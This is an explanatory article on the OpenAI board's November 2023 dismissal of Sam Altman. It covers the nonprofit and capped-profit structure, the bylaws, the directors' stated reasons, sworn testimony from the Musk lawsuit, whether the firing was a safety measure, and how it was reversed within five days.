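# Did the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 backfire as a safety check?

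## What power did OpenAI's board have over Sam Altman?

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, writing that he "was not consistently candid in his communications". Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had lost their seats. Some people call this a safety check that backfired. A safety check is a power to stop or correct an AI developer when its conduct endangers the public or its safety commitments. OpenAI's directors formally held such a power because they ran a charity whose mission was to make advanced AI safe and of benefit to everyone. An action backfires when it leaves its aim worse off than doing nothing would have. The law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) argue in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*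 that the dismissal backfired because its public failure showed that investors and staff could overrule the directors, which made later safeguards harder to impose.

The firing backfired as a safety check only if the directors acted for the sake of safety and safety ended up worse than if they had kept Altman. Both points are disputed, and both depend on what the few directors of a charity could do to the head of the company under it.

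### A charity on top of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware non-profit corporation with no shareholders. Its founding certificate irrevocably dedicated its property to charitable purposes and barred any director or private person from taking its income.

This worked until the computing bills grew. In March 2019 OpenAI announced that it needed to invest billions of dollars and that no existing legal form suited it, so it had set up a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, under the non-profit (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and anything above that went to the non-profit. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times what they had put in.

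The non-profit's board, not the investors, controlled the new company. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions on payouts.

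By 2023 OpenAI had more layers, which TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025) describes. The directors governed the non-profit, OpenAI, Inc., which wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC. The management company controlled the for-profit side. A holding company pooled the interests of the non-profit, the employees and the investors, and it owned most of the capped-profit company, OpenAI Global, LLC. Microsoft owned a minority economic interest in OpenAI Global.

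Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by 2023, starting with $1 billion in 2019, but it had no seat on the board. Much of the commitment was cloud computing rather than cash. As Fan and Nguyen describe the deal, Microsoft could collect up to half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recouped a set part of its investment. The directors alone would decide when OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licences would not cover technology from that point on. Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal about a minute before the public did, and it got a non-voting observer's seat on the board only after his return.

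In an ordinary start-up, venture investors buy preferred shares and insist on board seats, which they use to hire and fire management, and the board answers to the shareholders. OpenAI's directors were instead accountable to its mission. OpenAI stated on its website, "The Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors." Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, also described all commercial interests under the old arrangement as explicitly subordinate to the mission. The campaign had a reason to present the old arrangement favourably, but its description agrees with what OpenAI told its own investors in 2019.

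The directors had far less real authority, the practical ability to make a decision hold, than formal authority, the legal right to decide. One person whom Fortune (2023) interviewed in the week of the dismissal said that OpenAI's backers technically had little say in its governance but had "a lot to say because they provide the capital". The magazine's Jeremy Kahn went further in a passage that another Fortune (2023) article reprinted. He wrote that OpenAI relied entirely on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models, and that by taking most of its cash and computing power from one company it had in effect handed that company control, whatever the governance documents provided. Kahn was not writing with hindsight, since he published this on the Sunday, two days before the agreement that brought Altman back.

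Another gap in the design gets less attention. Nobody outside the board could vote a director in or out, which protected the directors from investors, as intended. But it also meant they had no shareholders or members to call on for support in a fight, and their beneficiary, humanity, couldn't act as a group to back them.

### Four signatures

OpenAI's bylaws, the charity's internal rules, took effect on 4 January 2016. They are public because California requires charities to register with its attorney general, and OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) includes them.

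The directors managed the organisation as its board and were also its only "members", who in a non-profit hold roughly the rights that shareholders hold in a company. (The founding certificate, filed four weeks before, provides for no members, a conflict that a court might have had to resolve if Altman had contested his removal.) Only the members could elect or remove a director, and they could remove one with or without cause. They could also act without a meeting, prior notice or a vote, as long as enough of them signed a written consent to carry the motion at a meeting that everyone attended. More than half of the directors could therefore remove a colleague from the board, without warning, by signing a document.

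Under the bylaws, the president was the chief executive, and the board could remove the president with or without cause. This decision belonged to the board rather than the members, and the board had stricter rules for acting. It could hold a meeting if every director, including the chief executive if he sat on the board, received at least 48 hours' notice by phone or email. It could also act in writing if every director signed.

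Four of the six directors could combine the two procedures to fire Altman by surprise. They could first sign a members' consent removing Altman and his ally Greg Brockman from the board. The four would then be the whole board, so their written consent would be unanimous and they could dismiss the chief executive immediately. This is an inference from the 2016 text. It would help explain why Brockman lost his seat that day although the directors wanted him to stay on as OpenAI's president. But they may have had other reasons for removing him, and Fortune reports that he was removed shortly after Altman's dismissal, not before it.

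The 2016 text may also have changed by 2023. It allows at most seven directors, but OpenAI listed eight in March 2019, so the members had either amended that clause by then or ignored it. A later analysis supports the central point. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who appeared as an expert for Elon Musk in the trial described below, compared the old rules with those of October 2025. Under the old rules, a simple majority of the non-profit board could dismiss the chief executive, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a summary of his analysis by the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks.

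The number of votes needed for a simple majority fell in 2023 because three of the board's nine members left. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, left in March to avoid conflicts of interest, since companies in his firm's portfolio might be using OpenAI's software. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, left in the same year that Musk founded a competitor, xAI. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left to run for president.

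| | Directors | OpenAI employees | Outside directors | Votes to remove a director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Early 2023 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| November 2023 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The employees in all three rows are Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The four directors who dismissed Altman had exactly the votes they needed on a board of six, but would have been one vote short on a board of nine. The three outside directors could not have dismissed him alone, so they needed one of the other two employees to vote against him.

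The same arithmetic partly explains why the empty seats stayed empty. The bylaws allowed the directors to fill vacancies but did not require it, and electing a new member took a majority of the directors present. With the board split three and three, neither the employees nor the outsiders could appoint anyone without a vote from the other side, and the new member might decide every later dispute. The New York Times reported in the week of the dismissal that the remaining directors had vetted candidates but could not agree on one. The stalemate was bad for Altman, because removing him took four votes with three seats empty and would have taken five on a full board of nine. He probably did not see it that way at the time.

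It also undid one of the safeguards that OpenAI advertised. OpenAI's website described the board as majority independent, and counted directors as independent if they held no equity in the company. That was a reasonable test for greed, but a better test of whether directors would stand up to the chief executive was whether they worked for him. By November 2023, half the board consisted of Altman and people who worked for him.

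### The six directors

Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015, when he was president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, and became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. He held no direct equity, only a small indirect interest through a Y Combinator fund. Brockman, another co-founder, was OpenAI's president and chaired the board. Sutskever, also a co-founder, was chief scientist and had come from Google. From the summer of 2023 he co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which sought ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He therefore worked most closely on AI safety of the three employees.

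The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. D'Angelo, who joined in 2018, ran the question-and-answer site Quora and had been chief technology officer of Facebook. McCauley, who also joined in 2018, had run GeoSim, a company that builds digital models of cities. Toner joined in 2021 with a stated focus on the safety and long-term effects of AI. She was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. McCauley and Toner both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

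Both women also had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them rank catastrophe from advanced AI among the most pressing problems. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker close to the movement. Open Philanthropy's former head, Holden Karnofsky, had sat on OpenAI's board in 2019.

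Commentators emphasized board members' ties to effective altruism in 2023, and Fan and Nguyen still do. They count Karnofsky, Toner and McCauley as adherents, question how independent such directors can be, and point out that Open Philanthropy had links to OpenAI's rival Anthropic. But their evidence consists of affiliations. They write only that these "may have influenced" the directors' decisions, and do not trace any vote to them. The board's makeup and the vote also do not fit the claim that the movement had seized the board. Karnofsky had left before 2023, and only two of the four votes against Altman came from people with ties to effective altruism, too few on a six-member board to remove him. The other two came from the chief scientist and D'Angelo, whose alleged conflict of interest was commercial. Quora was building Poe, a chatbot platform that some saw as a competitor to ChatGPT,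 though D'Angelo has described it as closer to a collaborator.

OpenAI's mission made safety the board's responsibility, and it bound all six members, including Altman. The mission does not settle whether safety also motivated the four who fired him, and the evidence on that comes from people with a lot at stake.

### Who is telling the story, and why

The first press accounts appeared during the five days, and most relied on unnamed sources. People who talked to reporters that weekend were trying to affect the outcome. On 18 November, outlets reported that the directors wanted Altman back; on the 19th, the directors appointed a different chief executive, Emmett Shear. The reports may well have been right that talks were under way, but they also helped the side that wanted his return to look inevitable. The New Yorker reported in an April 2026 investigation that Brian Chesky, the head of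 Airbnb, who was helping Altman, had passed unflattering material about the board to a journalist. The directors gave almost no public explanation at the time. Early coverage is therefore a good source for dates and announcements but a much weaker one for motives.

Two books followed in 2025. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote *The Optimist*, a biography for which Altman gave interviews. Karen Hao wrote *Empire of AI*, a much more hostile history of the company, and OpenAI declined to cooperate with her. Each had access that the other lacked, so an event they agree on is better supported than one that appears in only one of the books, though they may have shared some sources.

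Sworn evidence came out of a separate dispute, Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI companies. Musk had given OpenAI about 38 million dollars in its early years and left its board in 2018. He filed his first *Complaint* (2024) in a San Francisco state court in February 2024, but later dropped that case and started again in federal court, with Microsoft among the defendants. He accused them of "stealing a charity" by turning an organisation founded for the public benefit into a business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had made a binding promise to remain purely a non-profit, that advanced AI costs billions, and that Musk was trying to sabotage a competitor, having tried to take control of OpenAI himself in 2018.

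The trial opened in Oakland in the spring of 2026 and ran for about three weeks. On 18 May, after less than two hours, a jury of nine found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the case. The cut-off dates were in August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). The court therefore never had to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments (International Business Times, *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, 2026).

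Those dates all fall more than a year before November 2023, so the question that decided the case had nothing to do with the dismissal. Witnesses testified about the dismissal under oath, but the verdict neither confirmed nor rejected what they said. OpenAI's supporters therefore can't cite the verdict as clearing Altman of misleading his board, nor can Musk's supporters call it a technicality and treat his allegations as proven.

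Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The dismissal stands unless that court overturns it, and even a win for Musk would most likely send the claims back to the lower court rather than settle them. Some later headlines about an appeal concern a different suit, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres. That suit has failed twice in the lower court, and International Business Times reported over the summer that xAI had appealed.

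The witnesses in that trial had money or reputation at stake. Musk runs a competitor, and Altman and Brockman were defendants. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, testified while his company was also a defendant. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters outside court that Nadella had confirmed a duty to maximise profit for Microsoft, California Insider reported. Any chief executive in Nadella's position has that duty, though Toberoff meant it as an accusation, and the duty is a reason to read Nadella's account of the five days as a participant's. Schizer, the expert on the bylaws, was Musk's witness, but his point about majorities can be checked against documents, so it depends little on whose side he was on.

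Sutskever is the most valuable witness, but he has conflicting interests. Lawyers questioned him under oath in October 2025, and his deposition revealed the 52-page memo on Altman's conduct that he had sent to the three independent directors in the autumn of 2023. (The New Yorker describes a dossier of about seventy pages by Sutskever and others. The counts may differ because Sutskever wrote a separate document about Brockman.) He voted for the dismissal, then signed the staff letter against it and publicly apologised, so he has reasons to defend both decisions. By the time he testified he was running a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, but he still held a financial interest in OpenAI, so he had little to gain by disparaging it. His admissions about how the four directors carried out the dismissal also count against him, so they deserve more weight than his judgments of Altman, which relied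 heavily on what another executive, Mira Murati, had told him.

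## Why did the board fire him, and was it about safety?

The only reason the four directors gave for dismissing Altman was that he had not been consistently candid with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". They named no incident, and for months they added almost nothing. Toner described several incidents on a podcast in May 2024, Hagey's biography added others in 2025, and jurors saw sworn depositions from Toner and McCauley in May 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a "pattern of behavior" in Altman's honesty, his candour and his resistance to the board's oversight.

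Most of the incidents are small, and several could have an innocent explanation, but the directors argue that there were too many to explain away. Altman has answered few of them in detail. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo put the accusations of dishonesty to him in court, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of it, according to Gold and Delouya's CNN report that day, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. Altman called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal".

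### ChatGPT and the startup fund

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported in their live coverage of the trial. She testified that this didn't surprise her because she was used to the board not being informed about things, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). McCauley confirmed that the episode was among the reasons for the dismissal. Shivon Zilis, then still a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him, so she is a friendly witness for his side, but her account matches those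 of two directors who have no such ties.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, gave OpenAI's answer in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that the company had launched ChatGPT as a research project, on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a good answer to the charge that the launch was reckless, but it doesn't address the complaint that Altman left the outside directors to find out from strangers. Still, many boards would not expect notice of a research preview, and the directors kept Altman in his job for almost a year afterwards. The launch mattered to them mainly in retrospect, as an early example of Altman not keeping them informed.

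The OpenAI Startup Fund was a $175 million venture fund that invested in young companies under OpenAI's name. In a deposition excerpted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Toner said that founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board to find out, and in the exchange that followed the directors learned that Altman owned the fund.

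The directors worried that OpenAI was giving the fund's companies its engineers' time and expertise, and that the benefit might not come back to OpenAI's investors. They also worried that Altman owned the fund while sitting on the board as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI, the status that let him vote on conflicts between investors and the mission. Altman claimed that he did not benefit from the fund, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book. OpenAI later called his ownership a temporary arrangement and in 2024 passed control of the fund to someone else. His claim may well be true, since a person can own a fund on paper and take no profit from it, but the directors also complained that he had not told them he owned it.

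### What Altman said about safety reviews

Three complaints link the dismissal most directly to AI safety. They concern the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Toner later learned it had approved only one. According to Courthouse News, McCauley testified under oath that Altman had claimed three variants of ChatGPT were submitted, tested and reviewed, when only one had been through the DSB at the time. She was almost certainly describing the same episode. Altman might have confused features awaiting review with features that had passed it. Still, this complaint depends less on impressions than most of the others, because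 the DSB either had approved a feature or had not.

Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval. The complaint against Altman is that he did not tell the board about the test. McCauley confirmed that this was one of the reasons the board fired him. Her published answer does not establish when Altman found out, which matters a good deal in judging whether he was hiding anything.

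The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo is the best documented. Altman announced this faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board fired him. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that he had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the new model did not need to go through the DSB. She then checked with Jason Kwon, who had been the company's general counsel. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no, according to The Verge (2026).

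Murati is a strong witness on this point because she heard Altman's claim herself and checked it with the lawyer concerned. McCauley also recalled that the directors had seen screenshots about it. But Murati testified only that Altman had misreported legal advice, and nobody has shown that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review. Sutskever, who included the episode in his memo, thought at the time that he knew whether the model had gone through the DSB and whether Altman had wanted it to. He admitted in his deposition that he did not know. Altman could also have misunderstood his lawyers, although Murati did not think so.

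### The fight over board seats

The directors also believed that Altman was trying to choose who supervised him. Toner said this began in April 2023, when Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo should probably step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran a chatbot platform, Poe, that used other companies' language models, including OpenAI's.

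The directors had recently agreed that an unacceptable conflict meant close involvement with a company that trained its own frontier models, which Quora did not do. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman said instead that D'Angelo's being both a customer and a director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. Toner persuaded Altman by phone to raise the problem with D'Angelo before trying to remove him. She later found out that Altman either had never had the conversation or had only complained that Poe used Anthropic's models. She concluded that he and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had become a more active director.

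That conclusion about motive is the weakest part of her account. By the standards of most boards, a director whose company buys from OpenAI and also sells access to its competitors has a conflict of interest, whatever this board had agreed. The change in Brockman and Altman's reasons looks bad, but they could each have had their own.

The board was also deadlocked over adding a director with expertise in AI safety. Heath lists four people it considered, all known for work on AI risk: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Altman generally proposed people with a background in commercial start-ups. Toner agreed under questioning that he was "dragging his feet", and said that he had contributed to the deadlock, but did not say he caused it. His preference was reasonable, since OpenAI's revenue was growing fast and none of its three outside directors had run a business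 of that size. But with the board split three and three, he could also see that any of the four safety candidates would probably have given the outside directors a majority. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, Toner's former employer.

Toner also testified about a smaller incident, in which Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to the presidential campaign of Will Hurd, a former director whom he expected to return to the board. She, McCauley and D'Angelo told him that it seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. Toner saw the suggestion itself as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence".

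The last and most bitter of these disputes was over Toner's seat on the board. In October 2023 she and two co-authors published a paper on how governments and companies can show that their promises about AI are serious. It credited Anthropic with holding back its chatbot, Claude, and contrasted this with the rush that followed ChatGPT. By her account, Altman was furious. She said on a podcast, quoted by Fortune (2024), that he "started lying to other board members" to get her removed.

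Toner's critics have a point about the paper, in which an OpenAI director publicly compared the company unfavourably with a direct competitor. Even Sutskever, who voted with her to fire Altman a few weeks later, testified that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. He had discussed her removal with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it. Altman was entitled to want her off the board and to ask other directors for their votes.

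The directors objected to how Altman sought Toner's removal. McCauley testified that the board fired him partly because he had falsely claimed she had said Toner should obviously leave. If Sutskever was willing, Altman had three of the four votes he needed, and besides Toner, only McCauley and D'Angelo could supply the fourth. A false report that McCauley agreed would therefore have made the removal look settled when it was not. If Toner had been removed, OpenAI's employees would have held three of the five remaining seats.

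A person familiar with Altman's thinking told The New Yorker in December 2023 that he admitted to having been "ham-fisted" in trying to get a director removed, but denied manipulating the board. Toner said the directors were already discussing whether to fire Altman at the time. The episode hardened their view of him but did not start the process.

### Murati's complaints and the Sutskever memo

According to Toner, the process started when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, he testified, but had not planned it because it did not seem feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After three directors left in 2023, he had one. (News reports of the trial differ on whether he spent months or a year gathering evidence. In his deposition he said that he had considered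 the removal for a year and had collected the screenshots after the independent directors asked for them.)

Much of what he gave them came from Murati, who had also taken her doubts about Altman's leadership to board members. She complained that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person". She testified that he was "creating chaos" and at times deceptive. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that she answered "Not always" when asked whether she had found him candid and truthful by the autumn of 2023. She agreed that he had undermined her as chief technology officer and set executives against one another.

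Murati supplied most of the evidence, but she testified that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification after the dismissal. She apparently saw the evidence as grounds for making him a better manager.

Sutskever concluded the opposite. He began his 52-page memo, "Sam exhibits a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs," and went on to accuse Altman of pitting executives against one another. He testified in his deposition that the action he had thought appropriate was "termination."

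The lawyers questioned Sutskever on several parts of the memo, which vary a lot in seriousness. A section on the DSB set out the GPT-4 Turbo dispute. Another accused Altman of pitting people against each other, including Daniela Amodei against Murati, in the period before Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. Sutskever also faulted Altman for not taking a firm position when Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. In his deposition, Sutskever said his overall sense was that these conditions were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright. That complaint is about indecision and is hard to see as an accusation of lying.

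Sutskever had a more personal stake in the memo's section on Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher. He accused Altman of telling him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Pachocki's responsibilities had grown in the autumn of 2023 while Sutskever's had shrunk, according to press reports from the time, so Sutskever was describing a contest he was losing. Another section alleged that Altman had subtly retaliated against Murati after she gave him critical feedback. The memo reproduced her written review of Altman and his text messages with Brockman.

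Some of the material was gossip. The memo claimed that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has publicly denied that it fired Altman, and says it asked him to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. The memo also claimed that the payments company Stripe had "essentially" fired Brockman, which Sutskever had again heard only from Murati. Sutskever did not check these stories with the people they concerned, which later hurt the directors.

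In 2024 Toner went further than the memo's opening page, saying that two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman to the board and had supplied screenshots of his lying and manipulation. She did not name the executives in those remarks. Public testimony from Murati and Sutskever supports the charges of lying and of playing people off against one another, but neither is reported to have used the word "abuse" on the stand.

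### Were the directors trying to stop a dangerous model?

The firing could count as a "safety measure" in a narrow sense, if the directors wanted to stop a particular model or release they thought dangerous, or in a broad sense, if they wanted to recover their ability to supervise a company whose mission was safety. Much of the argument since 2023 has been between people who mean different things by the term.

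There is strong evidence that the firing was not about safety in the narrow sense. On 18 November Lightcap told staff in a memo that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or anything in OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Lightcap had customers to reassure and was one of the executives who pressed for a new board that weekend, so his memo alone does not settle the matter.

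The account of Emmett Shear, whom the directors appointed chief executive on 19 November, is harder to discount. He wrote that he had checked their reasoning before taking the job, and that they had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". He added that he would not have accepted without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. Shear had argued in public that AI development should slow down, so if the directors had been trying to halt a dangerous release, he would have had little reason to hide it and some reason to sympathise.

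Toner also denied that the board had fired Altman to slow OpenAI's work. When she left the board at the end of November 2023, she wrote that the decision had been about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, reached a similar conclusion about the motive in March 2024.

The directors' conduct fits these denials. They fired Altman on 17 November, eleven days after he announced GPT-4 Turbo, and did not announce the withdrawal of that model or any other. They also made Murati interim chief executive. As chief technology officer, she had been in charge of building and releasing the company's products, so she would have been an unusual choice if the directors had believed that one of its models threatened the public.

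Murati's statement that her criticism was "completely management related" doesn't prove that the firing had nothing to do with safety, though people have cited it as proof. She was describing her own complaints, not the directors' reasons. One of her examples of bad management was Altman's false claim about the DSB, which could equally be considered a safety issue.

The most dramatic version of the narrow theory concerned a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). On 22 November 2023, the day OpenAI announced the deal for Altman's return, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that several researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a powerful discovery. Q* could reportedly solve grade-school maths problems, which some people at OpenAI saw as a step towards AGI. The sources described the letter as one item on a longer list of grievances. The reporters had not seen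 the letter, and The Verge soon quoted another unnamed source who said that the board had never received one.

After two and a half years of depositions, books and testimony, there is still no good evidence that Q* got Altman fired. It is not among the incidents that McCauley confirmed, and the accounts that Toner, Murati and Sutskever have given under oath do not depend on it. Sutskever had wanted Altman out for at least a year, long before any letter in November. The project was real, and the earlier reports were probably right that researchers were excited about it. Later reports linked it to the work that became OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. The company released o1 in September 2024, with Altman in charge.

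### Supervision as a safety measure

There is much stronger evidence that the firing was about safety in the broad sense. A lawyer questioning McCauley went through six incidents, and she agreed that each had played a part in the decision.

| Incident | Person kept uninformed or misled | Concerned a DSB review |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress on adding a safety expert to the board | None | No |
| Claim that the DSB had approved three GPT-4 enhancements | The board | Yes |
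| GPT-4 test in India | The board | Yes |
| Launch of ChatGPT | The board | No |
| False report of McCauley's view of Toner | Other directors | No |
| Claim that GPT-4 Turbo needed no DSB review | Murati | Yes |

Five of the six concern what the directors knew or who sat with them on the board, and the sixth concerns a check meant to protect the public. The lawyer chose the list and McCauley mostly answered "yes", so it shows what the directors counted as reasons but not how much each one mattered. The list also omits the startup fund and the executives' complaints about Altman's management, which other testimony suggests mattered a good deal. Fortune (2025) noted that early accounts stressed Altman's communication with the board, particularly about AI safety, and that later reporting brought out the doubts of executives such as Murati and Sutskever.

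The directors made the supervision argument from the start, saying in their 17 November announcement that Altman's lack of candour was hindering them in their responsibilities. Toner and McCauley made the link to safety explicit in The Economist in May 2024, writing that his conduct had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and of internal safety protocols.

Whether the firing was a safety measure depends on how much a chief executive's honesty matters to safety. The directors had a strong argument that it mattered a lot at OpenAI, because they were part-time and could know whether a model had passed its review only if someone inside the company told them. Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at the company's offices about as often as the board met, and Toner lived at least part of the time in Washington. If Altman gave them false answers about reviews, even for minor features,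 they could not rely on his answers about a more dangerous system later. Toner said that all four directors had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", which she called a completely unworkable position for a board.

The argument's weakness is that it would cover nearly any firing. Boards of ordinary companies also dismiss executives who mislead them, and nobody calls that a safety measure. This case differs because half of the incidents McCauley confirmed involved safety reviews, and the board existed to serve a safety mission. But the directors had not found that any of those lapses had harmed anyone, and their dispute with Altman was also over board seats. He had tried to remove two of the three outside directors within seven months, so the directors had a personal interest, as well as a public one, in acting before he tried again.

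Sutskever fits the broad description least well. Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reports that he told the court Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. Yet most of the parts of his memo that lawyers examined are about how Altman treated senior colleagues, including Sutskever, and within weeks of the vote he had been willing to remove the director who had joined the board to work on safety. The three outside directors could reasonably claim to be defending the board's power to supervise the company, but they needed Sutskever's vote, and the evidence suggests he mainly wanted a different chief executive.

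## How was the decision undone in five days?

On Thursday 16 November 2023 the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati interim chief executive. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, though no court or regulator had forced them to. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, asked on X whether the board had met legally and with proper notice, but the reversal didn't depend on the answer. People without a vote on the board had other ways to make the decision fail.

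| Date (Pacific time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thu 16 Nov | Four directors sign the dismissal and tell Murati that night |
| Fri 17 Nov | At noon the directors tell Altman and publish the news; Brockman and several researchers resign by night; investors freeze the staff share sale |
| Sat 18 Nov | Microsoft prepares a subsidiary that could employ Altman; the directors talk to Anthropic on this day or the next |
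| Sun 19 Nov | Altman negotiates at OpenAI's offices; the directors appoint Emmett Shear instead; Microsoft announces that it will hire Altman |
| Mon 20 Nov | Nearly all staff, including Sutskever, sign a letter threatening to leave |
| Tue 21 Nov | Both sides accept a new board, and OpenAI announces Altman's return late that night |

Some accounts date the return to 22 November because it was already Wednesday on the east coast.

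### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, models the difference between the two kinds of authority. An owner has the right to choose a project, and a manager works under her. Both try to find out which projects are good. The owner succeeds with probability E and the manager with probability e. If the owner succeeds, she picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the manager succeeds, she accepts his proposal, because choosing without information could be disastrous. His proposal is worth αB to her, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely his interests match hers. Her expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of finding out, is EB + (1 − E)eαB.

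The manager makes the real decision whenever he is informed and his superior is not. This happens with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the chance that the superior is informed and e is the chance that the manager is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a part-time board informs itself about one decision in ten and a full-time chief executive about nine in ten. The chief executive then makes the real decision 81% of the time, although the board has the legal right to overrule him. The directors complained of something close to this. In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever and Murati gave them a source of information other than Altman, and they used their existing authority to fire him.

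Aghion and Tirole's model explains the run-up to the firing better than the five days that followed. In the basic model, the owner gets her way once she is informed, because the manager can't take the project elsewhere. But OpenAI consisted mostly of about 770 people and the computers they used in Microsoft's data centres, and both could have gone on working for Altman under another name. So besides information, the directors needed enough of the people who would carry out their decision to accept it rather than leave.

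### Altman and the first people to leave

Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when Sutskever read him the decision on a video call. He flew home to San Francisco that day and set up what he described to The New Yorker as a "sort of government-in-exile". Chesky, the investor Ron Conway and Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications adviser, joined by phone and video, sometimes for hours a day. Some of OpenAI's executives camped in the hallways of his house, and lawyers worked in an office next to his bedroom. Altman says his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day.

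Altman also says he did not at first want the job back. The blogger thezvi disputes this in *OpenAI #16*, pointing to the war room at the house. Altman's texts suggest that any reluctance was brief. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, less than a day after the dismissal, Nadella asked whether he was free to talk, Altman replied that he was on a board call, and Nadella wrote back, "Good."

The campaign had an easy task because the directors gave almost no reasons for the firing, so Altman's side could supply its own. Lehane said that "effective altruists" had staged a coup. Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director who also sat on Microsoft's board, called around to find out whether Altman had done something unforgivable, such as embezzlement or sexual harassment, and found nothing. This was probably the most useful fact of the weekend for investors, because they could then support Altman without much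 fear of what might come out.

The New Yorker reported that during the campaign, Altman told Murati his allies were "going all out" and "finding bad things" to damage her reputation and those of others who had moved against him. The magazine relied on one person with knowledge of the conversation, and Altman says he does not recall it.

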